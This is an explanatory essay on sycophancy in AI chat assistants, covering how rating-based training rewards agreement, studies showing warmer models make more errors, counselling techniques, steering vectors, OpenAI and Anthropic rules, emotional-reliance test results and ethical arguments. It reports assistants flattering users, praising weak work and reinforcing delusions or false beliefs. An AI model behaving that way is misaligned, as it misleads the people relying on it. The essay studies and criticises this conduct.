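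Abbey made her discovery by accident, but it resembles the rough check of submitting your own work as if it were a stranger's. It changed her opinion of all the earlier support, including the parts that may have been deserved. Her manager might have behaved badly, but ChatGPT saying so was no longer evidence of it.

These are a handful of people whom a journalist found by asking for users who enjoyed encouragement, so their accounts don't show how common such a change of heart is. The three-week trial found no sign of it, perhaps because the trial was too short or because people in a trial depend less on what the assistant tells them. Some of Caddy's interviewees did not regret the comfort. Nadia, who had to revise for an exam three weeks after her father died, said that talking to Claude had given her the right mixture of grief counselling and exam preparation. Luca still called a chatbot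 a "decent enough proxy" for human validation.

Users of the same chatbot can have opposite opinions of it. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) reports comments from people who had tried a chatbot meant to help them see a stressful situation differently. One person got no new ideas from it but valued the confirmation that they had "explored every opportunity". Another wrote, "Lots of validation. It might have been better if it had challenged me." The first person seems to have wanted to know whether they had missed anything, and the validation was useful for that only if the chatbot would have told them about something they had missed.

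The wording of a question can prompt a more considered judgement, so researchers don't always have to wait months for one. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had an AI model polish advice that people or GPT-4o had written. Raters preferred the polished human advice when they chose the best answer overall, but favoured the polished GPT-4o advice when they considered long-term benefit. A company that asks only which reply people like better may therefore choose a different reply from one that asks which will help more in the long run. Raters could only guess at the long-term benefit, so neither question measures it.

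### How preferences feed back into training

A preference for agreement matters more when a company trains its models on it. Kumar and colleagues cite an early demonstration by Sharma and colleagues (2023) for the finding that models trained on human ratings often become sycophantic because raters prefer replies that match their own views. Yu and Rau cite the same work and note that a reply that affirms the user may be preferred to a more truthful one.

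The mechanism can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Many companies train a grading model on pairs of replies, where a person has marked the better one in each pair. A common formula assumes that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the scores that the grading model gives the two replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user, and that people prefer the agreeing one 55% of the time. The formula then gives the agreeing reply a lead of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. The lead is small, but the agreeing reply has it every time. A model trained only to raise its score would learn to agree in nearly all such cases, not in 55% of them, and the 45% of people who preferred the other reply would hardly ever see it.

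In practice, companies limit how far this training can move a model, and a reward for accuracy can easily outweigh 0.2. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests what can happen when the balance between such signals shifts. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* raises the concern that users' preference for validating chatbots could make it hard to deploy ones that open people up to new perspectives.

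If companies were competing to please users in this way, assistants should be getting steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the same 60 opening messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

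The absence of a trend is reassuring, but the messages were about matters such as savings, taxes and voting. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations, which found that sycophancy was most common in advice about relationships. It also found that users can push an assistant towards validation as they talk, which a test of opening messages would miss. The pressure from ratings may also exist without producing a trend, if companies are working against it.

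### Differences between tasks and between people

Readers in Yu and Rau's study tolerated more validation in personal conflicts than in workplace ones, and current models also seem to offer more of it in personal conflicts. Yu and Rau gave ten models 20 real conflicts, half from workplaces and half from a Reddit forum for ranting, and had the models score one another's replies for sycophancy. Replies to the personal conflicts scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest for sycophancy, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the highest. This ranking is less certain because AI models did the scoring.

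The match between what people tolerate and what models provide is only partly good, because an assistant often has less information about a family argument than about a budget dispute.

Users' tastes also differ on more than tone. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, built their system around two contrasts that recur in surveys of chatbot users, warm versus impersonal and concise versus thorough. These can combine in any way, so a user may well want a reply that is warm and short. Some people who ask for a plain assistant may mainly object to reading three sentences of sympathy before the answer, and might not mind a single kind one.

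The same person can also want different things at different times, as the creative writers did at different stages of a book. Shen and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a brief recommendation when a decision is urgent but a full explanation when exploring an unfamiliar topic. Their system tries to infer the preferred style from each request instead of setting it once per user. It scored better than a fixed style, although AI models did the judging and the researchers had rewritten the requests to express a preference.

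Culture may matter too. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, and they expect that the effects of an affirming assistant could be larger, smaller or even reversed where norms about seeking support differ. The Collective Intelligence Project's 77% covers 70 countries, but the share could differ widely between a country where friends are expected to take your side and one where they are expected to tell you when you're wrong.

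## Whether an assistant can be warm without agreeing

Many people who distrust friendly assistants would welcome one that was kind and still told them when they were wrong. Experiments seem to conflict on whether this is possible. Cheng and her co-authors varied the tone of short replies about a quarrel and found that it made no significant difference to how right people felt, although approval made a large difference. But the Oxford researchers found that models trained to sound warmer also got more facts wrong and agreed with more mistakes.

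Both results can be true because the two teams changed different things. Cheng's team controlled what each reply approved of, so they could pair a friendly tone with disapproval. The Oxford team changed the model, and the content of its answers changed along with the tone.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how training can tie together two traits that a writer can easily keep apart. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and half of the replies that a model might give are warm and half are cold. Of the warm replies, 60% agree with the mistake, and of the cold ones, 20% do. Now suppose that training raises the share of warm replies to 90% and changes nothing else:

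- agreement before training: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40
- agreement after training: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

Agreement rises by 16 percentage points although nobody rewarded it. Training that instead removed every agreeing reply from the original mix would also reduce warmth, from a half of replies to a third, because it would leave 20 warm corrections for every 40 cold ones. This may be why a model became less warm when researchers used steering vectors to push it away from sycophancy.

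But the original mix already contained warm corrections, which made up 40% of the warm replies. A developer who wants more of them has to reward warmth and accuracy together, rather than warmth alone. The calculation covers only agreement with users' mistakes, so it doesn't explain why the Oxford models also did worse on plain trivia.

### How counsellors accept a feeling and question a belief

Counsellors have spent decades learning to be warm without agreeing. In the 1950s the American psychologist Carl Rogers argued that people change more easily when a therapist accepts them without conditions, an attitude he called unconditional positive regard. Accepting a client as a person doesn't mean approving of everything the client does. Rogers also thought therapists should be genuine, which rules out praise they don't mean.

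Marsha Linehan, who developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people at high risk of suicide, made validation a deliberate technique. She found that clients felt misunderstood when therapists only pressed them to change, but acceptance alone left their problems in place, so she combined the two. A therapist using her method validates only the part of a reaction that makes sense. If a client got drunk after a row, the therapist can acknowledge that it makes sense to want to stop feeling awful and still point out that the drinking made the next day worse.

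William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, which began as a way to help problem drinkers. They warn counsellors against the "righting reflex", the urge to correct people at once, because people who feel pushed tend to argue for staying as they are. A counsellor using this method asks what the client already knows, asks permission to add something, gives the information, and then asks what the client makes of it.

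This patience works better for decisions that belong to the client, such as whether to drink less, than for urgent factual mistakes. A counsellor may also have months with a client and can see the client's face, while an assistant may get a single message from someone who reads two lines of the reply and closes the app.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-year-old has had a cold for four days and that nobody in the house has slept. The doctor wouldn't prescribe antibiotics, so the parent plans to give the child some tablets left over from last winter. A warm reply could be:

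"Four nights without sleep would wear anyone out, and it's hard to come home from the doctor with nothing to give her. I wouldn't give her the leftover antibiotics, though. They don't work on viruses, which cause colds, so they won't help her and could upset her stomach or cause an allergic reaction. If she is struggling to breathe, is hard to wake or has stopped drinking, she needs medical help tonight. How is she now?"

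The first sentence validates the parent's exhaustion and frustration without suggesting that the doctor was wrong. The correction comes second, before the explanation, in case the parent stops reading. One way to check a reply like this is to delete the friendly parts and see whether the remaining advice is what a good but brusque pharmacist would give, as it is here.

Small changes would spoil it. "You know your daughter best" sounds supportive, but here it leaves the decision to someone with a false belief about antibiotics. "I completely understand why you want to try the tablets" is more ambiguous, and a tired parent could take it as permission.

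Real assistants make this second kind of mistake. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters assessed how GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded to users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. One rater wrote that GPT-5 "consistently challenged the user's inaccurate claims" but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. Another noted that, in a single sentence, it had redirected the user but also reinforced the delusion by borrowing the user's vocabulary. GPT-5 still came across better than GPT-4o, which one rater described as growing more sycophantic as it told the user "I am here for you". These are individual raters' comments, so they don't show how often either fault occurs, but they suggest that a model can learn to offer sympathy before the facts and still sympathise with the false belief.

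### Instructions against agreeing

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to agree automatically. Such instructions partly helped in several of the experiments described earlier. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, still gave more favourable feedback on work the user claimed to like, even when told to be objective. An instruction also doesn't change the tendencies the model learned in training, which may reappear when the user pushes back.

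The content of the instruction matters too. An obvious choice is to require the assistant to state only facts. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tested this idea in a mathematical model of a conversation between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this simulated user could spiral into near-certainty about something false. Forcing the chatbot to be factual made these spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

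A simple case shows how true statements can mislead. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is plotting against them, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten facts bear on the question. Five are each twice as likely if the suspicion is right, and the other five are each twice as likely if it is wrong. Someone who hears all ten should stay at 10%, because the facts cancel out. If the chatbot mentions only the first five, and the user assumes that it is being impartial, the odds double five times:

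1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32/9

That is a probability of about 78%, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the conversation because every statement was true. A better instruction would therefore ask for the main facts on each side, which is harder to check because someone has to decide which facts those are.

Instructions can also make an assistant tiresome. If it is told to challenge every claim, it will object to sound plans as well as bad ones, and users may learn to skip its objections.

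### Training for both at once

Changing the training should have a deeper effect than adding an instruction. One approach is to train the model on many examples in which the user's opinion has no connection with the right answer, as Wei and colleagues at Google did in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They took claims with known answers, attached an invented user's opinion to each, and fine-tuned models to answer correctly regardless of that opinion. The models became less likely to repeat a user's opinion. The examples weren't especially warm, so the study doesn't show that training can reduce agreement while keeping a friendly tone. A developer who wanted both could use examples of kind disagreement, like the reply about the leftover tablets.

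Another approach is to reward warmth and accuracy together. If a company simply adds the two scores, a wrong answer can make up for its low accuracy score by being very warm, much as flattery did in the earlier calculation about thumbs-up ratings. The company can prevent this by counting warmth only when the answer is correct, so that the model scores highest when it is both right and kind.

This rule depends on how well the grader can judge accuracy. An automated grader can check a sum reliably, but it may not be able to determine whether a sister deserved an angry message. When it can't, it will mark warm but unwarranted approval as correct, and training will reward the behavior the company wanted to avoid. Joint rewards should therefore work better for medical facts than for quarrels. The preliminary run by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues doesn't test this idea, because it rewarded empathy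 without also rewarding accuracy.

The largest developers train for many qualities together. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, OpenAI writes that it used a large and varied set of worked examples to teach the model its rules of conduct, and that it also taught the model how to respond to signs of mental health problems. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental caveats, so the gains in safety did not come from scolding people more. That is encouraging, but the report has no measure of how warm people found Astra's replies, and so many parts of the training changed that nobody outside OpenAI could say which one helped.

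### Adjusting traits inside the model

Researchers can also reduce sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues compared a model's average activity when it wrote sycophantic replies with its activity when it wrote ordinary ones. Subtracting the difference, called a steering vector, while the model wrote made its replies less sycophantic, but subtracting large multiples of it also damaged the model's general abilities.

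They then tried adding the sycophancy vector during training and removing it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy in the training examples, training changes the model's weights less in that direction, so the model is less sycophantic once the vector is gone. In the two small models they tested, this limited the unwanted change and preserved more of the models' general ability than training without the vector and subtracting it later.

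A company could try the same method when making an assistant warmer, so that the model learns the friendly tone in the examples without any agreement that comes with it. Whether this would work depends on how much the sycophancy vector overlaps with warmth. If the vector also supplies some of the friendliness, the assistant will end up less warm than the company intended.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

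The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, assumes that a model can change its tone without changing its content. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules have different levels of authority. Defaults on tone and style are at the lowest level, and a model may depart from them based on hints in the conversation. A user who writes a tearful message can therefore get a gentler reply without asking for one. Truthfulness and objectivity are a level higher, and only an explicit instruction can change them. OpenAI writes that these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". If the tearful user asks about an angry message to their sister, the model should give the same verdict on it as it would give a calm user.

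The rule against sycophancy follows the same pattern. In the versions OpenAI published in 2025, the assistant may empathise with a user's reasons for an opinion but should not change its own position just to agree. It should also act as a firm sounding board for people's work instead of handing out praise.

Some rules are at the highest level, where no user can switch them off. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company added a section at this level called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. The same update added examples of how to respond to delusions and mania by acknowledging feelings without reinforcing false ideas, which is close to Linehan's rule for therapists. OpenAI has also promised not to train its models to maximise time on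 the site that doesn't benefit users, and never to intentionally compromise objectivity through ChatGPT's standing instructions. The second promise covers only intentional compromises, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model sycophantic without anyone intending it.

Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution. The version published in January 2026 relies less on ranked rules and more on explaining its reasons, but it is stricter about honesty. It rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a present you dislike. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". In one example, a user whose pet died of an illness a vet could have treated asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer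 than they were, and that the grief reflects how much the person cared.

Anthropic's test for reliance on Claude is whether users would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and relying on Claude for that is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help. OpenAI's rule mostly covers what the model should avoid, while under Anthropic's the model has to judge what a particular user would want later, which an assistant could easily get wrong after three messages.

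The pet example also shows where warmth without agreement is difficult. The honest reply is kinder than a flat "yes" but less comforting than the lie, and a grieving owner might notice what it leaves out.

### How well the models follow the rules

Written rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because what they learn in training can carry over to new situations in unintended ways. The Oxford models are a good example of this problem.

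Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the rules for text conversations, from safety to personality. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

The improvement over GPT-4o is probably real, but some of it comes from judging an old model by rules OpenAI wrote later. The model that did the grading also got the top score, and it may have favoured its own style. The prompts were everyday ones, and none repeatedly pressed the model to give in. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Because the score combines all the rules, it can't show whether a model has become less sycophantic.

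OpenAI tests emotional reliance separately. OpenAI introduced the measure with an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, to check for replies that break its policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, that update raised compliance from 50% to 97%. Later tests use a simulated user who keeps up a long conversation and tries to draw the model into bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of acceptable replies for several versions of ChatGPT:

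| Model | Long simulated conversations | Difficult prompts from users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 96.1% | 92.1% |

OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest scores of the four in the table, so a model could improve on it and still do worse than the June version of ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the drop between June and August too small to be statistically reliable, and it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users.

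Even when a high percentage of replies are acceptable, many conversations can include a bad one. If each reply independently has a 96.1% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all ten replies in a conversation are acceptable is about 67%. At 98.9%, it is about 90%. Bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true figures higher, and OpenAI chose the test cases because they were hard. Still, two or three percentage points per reply could matter to someone who talks to an assistant for an hour every night.

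Voice conversations look worse. In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-Live voice models, 82% of GPT-Live-1's replies were acceptable on emotional reliance, compared with 88% for the older voice model. The new model did much better on requests for help with illegal acts (97% compared with 74%), so progress on one kind of safety doesn't guarantee progress on emotional reliance. OpenAI had earlier found the most emotional engagement among heavy users of voice mode.

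Outside groups have run broader tests. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggle with less clear ones, such as a request for a story or role play about suicide. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models were generally good at emotional support and poor at supporting users' own learning and agency. They differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 in how often they did helpful things.

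That last result gives some support to the idea that the traits are separable. The gap in helpfulness between the models that avoided the most harm and the rest was fairly small, and it should have been much larger if helpful and harmful behaviour always rose together. But the helpful behaviours in ImpactBench include far more than warmth, and an AI model did the scoring, although human experts agreed with it in 83% of the cases they reviewed.

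Tests of emotional reliance can't show whether an assistant can be warm without agreeing either, because one that gave every lonely user only a helpline number might score 100%. To find out, researchers need one group of people to rate the warmth of the replies and another to check whether the same replies corrected the user's mistake.

### Settings that let users choose the tone

Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to turn its warmth and enthusiasm up or down. They can also change how often it uses emoji and choose an overall style. These settings appeal to both sides of the dispute because people who want a friendly assistant and those who want neutral answers can each choose the tone they prefer.

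Under OpenAI's rules, the settings should change only the tone. Warmth is a matter of style, and users who ask for more of it have not explicitly asked for a different standard of truth. It is less certain that the models follow this rule. The settings presumably work by adding instructions to the system prompt, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational in January 2026. In the Oxford experiments, adding a request for warmth to the system prompt often increased errors, though by less than fine-tuning did. Those experiments used older models, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's accuracy or agreement at different warmth settings.

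A colder assistant can still agree too readily, so someone who wants to hear objections has to ask for them, for example with a custom instruction to give the strongest case against any plan. ChatGPT has no obvious setting for how much it agrees, perhaps because "less agreement" sounds like a worse product. A user can also tell the assistant to always take their side, and whether companies should allow that is a separate ethical question.

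The default matters more than the settings if few people change them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said how many people do, or who they are. People who turn warmth down probably already notice and dislike flattery, and those most easily swayed by a friendly answer have the least reason to look for the setting. OpenAI also announced five changes to the default style of ChatGPT's everyday model between January and May 2026. One made it more conversational, the next made it more measured, and another cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

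Users can run a rough test of whether a warmth setting changes more than the tone. They can ask about the same quarrel in two new chats, one with warmth turned up and one with it turned down, and compare the advice, ignoring the friendly sentences. If the advice differs, the setting has probably changed more than the tone. Assistants often give different answers to the same question anyway, so the test is worth repeating.

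## Arguments for and against giving people the warmer assistant

ChatGPT users can turn up its warmth, and they can also tell it to take their side in everything. Whether OpenAI should let them is an ethical question that experiments can only partly answer. People who argue about it mostly appeal to welfare, choice, honesty or neutrality. Arguments from welfare and choice support the warmer assistant. Arguments from honesty and neutrality seem to count against it, although they are mostly objections to the assistant agreeing with users rather than to its warm tone.

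### Welfare

1. People are better off when they feel understood.
2. A warm assistant makes people feel understood.
3. What the warmth costs them is smaller than what they gain.

Therefore, companies should give people the warm assistant.

A sceptic could say that feeling understood is worth little unless somebody understands. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people the experience of a wonderful life while they float in a tank. He thought that most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot may be in a milder version of the same situation. But talking to a chatbot for ten minutes after a row doesn't mean giving up everything else, as entering the tank does. Relief from distress is also worth having for its own sake, as people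 assume when they take painkillers. The premise that feeling understood is good for people is safe if it means only that this is one good thing among several. It is weak as a claim about lasting welfare, since a month with a more sociable chatbot made no measurable difference to people's emotional health.

The evidence that warm assistants make people feel understood is fairly good, but some of the effect may come from the assistant agreeing with them. In the letter to Science that Simanaitis quotes, Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy may make an assistant seem less empathetic. If so, a company that removed the flattery would lose some of the comfort, though counsellors' methods suggest that much of it would remain.

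The claim about harm is the hardest to defend. In the Oxford experiment, warm models gave about seven more wrong answers per hundred questions. If each of 100 users gains one unit of comfort from a warm reply, and seven of them get a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided, the warmth is worthwhile only when the average mistake does less than about 14 units of harm (100 ÷ 7). A mistake about where a fashion designer was born does almost no harm, but a mistake about a heart attack could outweigh all the comfort in the other 99 conversations.

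Li and colleagues similarly grade sycophantic replies by how far they depart from the truth and how much depends on them. The calculation also leaves out other people. If an assistant comforts a user by persuading them that they were right to insult their sister, the sister doesn't get an apology.

A defender can answer that the figure of seven is for models from 2024, that another team attributes much of it to the training rather than the warmth, and that the sister's loss comes from agreement. These are good answers, but they mean the welfare argument now supports only a warm tone that doesn't bring agreement or errors with it, and a company has to show that its assistant has such a tone.

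### Choice

A user might reply that their comfort is nobody else's to calculate. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and the classic case against it is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may force adults to do something only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. Applied to chatbots, the argument runs:

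1. Adults may decide for themselves what conversations to have, as long as they harm nobody else.
2. Many adults want a warm assistant, and some want a flattering one.
3. Withholding it for their own good is paternalism, which is wrong.

Therefore, companies should let adults have it.

Mill's principle allows an assistant to mention the sister's side before helping with the angry message, because Mill thought that we may reason with people, and even plead with them, about choices that are theirs to make. He also allowed an exception to the principle. If someone is about to walk onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. A user who wants support for the message may likewise not know that the sister was ill, but a chatbot always has time to give a warning, so the exception does not apply.

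The more serious doubt is whether the preference is really the user's own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. If they take the drug, they get what they want but aren't free in the way that matters to them. Someone who asks a chatbot for praise every night and wishes they didn't is in a similar position, so the fact that they chose it is a poor defence of the company that supplies the praise.

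Companies also contribute to people's desire for an assistant that agrees with them. Schneier argues in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that companies make chatbots sycophantic for profit, and that nothing about the technology requires it. Cheng and colleagues found that people trust an agreeing assistant more and return to it more readily, so using one could strengthen their desire for agreement.

However, all tastes are shaped by something, and we don't usually dismiss a love of opera because someone's parents encouraged it. The wish for flattery is also older than chatbot companies. Some thirty years ago, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people preferred computers that praised them. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving, so wanting to want something doesn't show that the desire arose in a healthy way.

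A better test is whether users would keep the preference after learning how it arose. TechRadar's interviews suggest that some would and others wouldn't, so a company can't assume which is true of a particular user.

Even if the preference for flattery is the user's own, a company that declines to supply it doesn't force anyone to do anything, just as a bookshop doesn't coerce its customers by not stocking horoscopes. But declining can still be paternalistic, depending on the company's motive and how many other companies offer flattery. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* cites Simon Clarke's definition, on which an act is paternalistic if it aims to close an option that would otherwise be open to someone. If a handful of companies removed the flattering option for users' own good, that would be paternalistic under this definition.

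Making the assistant plain by default, with a setting for warmth, takes no options away from users, but it might still be paternalistic in a weaker sense. Stokke also describes an example by Danny Scoccia, in which a father pays his teenage son $50 for every drug test he passes. The son is as free to take drugs as before, but his father has made one choice more attractive for the son's own good. Paternalism this mild is hard to condemn, and a company has to pick some default.

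Opponents of paternalism should also object when a warm assistant spares a writer's feelings by calling a weak story ready for publishers, because the assistant has decided for the writer what they can bear to know. The choice argument therefore defends flattery well only when the user has asked for it.

### Honesty

1. Comforting someone with a falsehood wrongs them, even if they welcome it.
2. A warmer assistant comforts people with falsehoods.
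3. The comfort does not make up for the wrong.

Therefore, companies should not give people the warmer assistant.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok defended a strong moral presumption against lying and considered lies from the perspective of the people told them. In a passage that Stokke quotes, she writes that people who discover an important lie realize it kept them from choosing "according to the most adequate information available". A writer who sends a weak novel to 40 agents because an assistant praised it has lost the chance to make an informed choice, even if the praise was pleasant.

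Many people judge well-meant lies more kindly than Bok did. In *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014), 196 people each judged a player in a game. The player knew that a computer had picked the number 4 and had to tell a partner which number it was. Telling the truth would probably earn the player $2 and the partner nothing, while lying would probably earn the player $1.75 and the partner $1. People rated players who lied as less honest than players who told the truth (3.50 compared with 5.06 on a seven-point scale) but more moral (5.03 compared with 4.30).

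The truth-tellers in that game were selfish as well as honest, whereas a friend who points out a weak chapter usually means well. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) therefore varied honesty and intentions separately. It measured trust by whether people would hand a player money in the hope of getting some back. Good intentions greatly increased this trust, and lying made no difference to it. But well-meant lies reduced trust in another game, where people had to decide whether to rely on what a player told them. People consult an assistant mostly for what it tells them, so it needs this second kind of trust.

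A liar can also easily tell that a lie helps when it earns the recipient money, because nearly everyone would rather have a dollar than nothing. An assistant that praises a bad draft has to guess what is good for the writer. In seven studies with 2,260 people, *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) found that recipients think worse of liars who make such guesses, even when the lie gets the recipients the outcome they prefer. Recipients doubted the liars' good intentions and felt that the lie violated their autonomy. Saying "I only meant to help" afterwards did not restore the liar's moral standing, according to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*. These findings largely support the part of Bok's case that rests on how people see a lie once they discover it, though public opinion can't settle whether a lie is wrong.

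The honesty argument is weakest where it claims that warm assistants say false things, since an assistant can be kind without saying anything untrue. But an assistant can still deceive people while saying only true things. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* describes a doctor who has seen early signs of bad news but enters the patient's room looking cheerful and says, truthfully, that the final test results will arrive tomorrow. A breezy reply to a worrying blood test could mislead a patient in the same way, even if every statement in it were true.

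Leaving things out has a similar problem. *The surprising costs of silence* (2018) reports seven experiments with 3,883 people on kind lies and kind omissions. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, but their listeners often disagreed. An assistant that praises the two best lines of a poem and keeps quiet about the rest may meet its designers' standards and leave its user feeling cheated. So the premise is not true of warmth in itself, but a company has to check the impression its assistant leaves as well as the sentences it writes.

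Some comforting lies still seem harmless. In 2022 Levine proposed that people accept a lie when the truth would cause "unnecessary harm", meaning pain that nobody can learn from. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which participants considered a manager who knows that an employee will soon lose their job. When the employee asks for news on a Friday afternoon, just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie. If the employee was getting married the next day, 52% thought so. One participant wrote that if a careless driver killed their dog, they would rather hear that it had died peacefully in its sleep.

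Anthropic's rules for Claude forbid that lie. The dog's owner is easy to sympathise with, but an assistant applies the same habits to everyone. Suppose 100 writers ask for feedback, and half of them have written something good. If the assistant praises only good work, writers can rely on its praise. If it also praises 40 of the 50 weak pieces out of kindness, its praise is right only 56% of the time (50 out of 90), barely above the 50% of pieces that are good overall. The writers of good work then learn little from being praised, even though the praise they received was true.

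Mill made much the same objection to convenient lies in *Utilitarianism*, arguing that they weaken people's trust in one another. The habit is also hard to limit. Bok observed that people count many more serious lies as white lies, according to a review of her book in The New York Review of Books. An assistant that may tell a harmless lie about a dog needs a reliable way to recognize when a lie would be serious, such as one about a blood test, and current assistants often know too little about the user to do that.

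### Neutrality

If an assistant can mislead people through its manner and what it leaves unsaid, it might seem safest for it to stay out of their lives altogether, especially since it talks to so many of them. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner, and a slight slant in its answers changes what one in a hundred of them does. Depending on the slant, 10,000 more couples would separate, or stay together when they shouldn't. A marriage counsellor with the same slant who sees 50 couples a year would change one outcome every two years.

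1. An assistant that advises many millions of people has far more influence than any human adviser.
2. Nobody should use that much influence to take sides in how people live.
3. A neutral assistant takes no sides.

Therefore, assistants should be neutral.

An affirming assistant favours the person typing in every quarrel, though it may seem to have no overall slant because it encourages one person to leave and another to stay, depending on what each wants. If two sisters quarrel and both consult it, each may come away surer that the other should apologise. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns that nudging so many people towards Claude's own views could have an outsized effect on society. It concludes that Claude should help people reason well, but it does not forbid Claude to have or share a view.

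A ban on taking sides would mislead people wherever one side is mistaken, as a warm model did when it said that there were differing opinions about the moon landings. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind on this. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours in the first Model Spec. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that, by the 2025 version, OpenAI expected its models to take clear stances on issues such as disinformation. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as a breach of honesty.

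Some personal questions have clear answers too. If a woman writes that her husband hit her and asks whether she is overreacting, an assistant that surveys perspectives on marital conflict would fail her. Defenders of neutrality can accept this and limit the rule to questions on which reasonable people differ because they value different things, such as whether to have a third child. This is a sensible rule, but somebody has to make a non-neutral decision about which questions it covers.

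Critics also doubt that a neutral assistant is possible, because every reply steers people a little and even silence has effects. Ryu, Kim and colleagues, in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, count withholding a challenge as passive sycophancy. By that standard, an assistant that politely declines to comment on the message to the sister has indulged the user. Still, an assistant can avoid the worst steering even if it can't avoid all of it, and one that leaves some things out is better than one that directs users only to what benefits its maker.

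The argument for neutrality does not require a cold tone. A detached answer can be cruel to someone whose father has just died, and an assistant can offer sympathy without taking sides in any dispute. Users who ask for neutrality may also want an unemotional style, which is a reasonable preference, but a large audience is not a reason for a company to impose that style on everyone.

### Judging the relationship instead of the reply

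All four arguments are easiest to apply to a single reply, but some of the worst fears about warm assistants concern their effects over years. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging an AI by its continuing influence on a person's psychology, behaviour and relationships.

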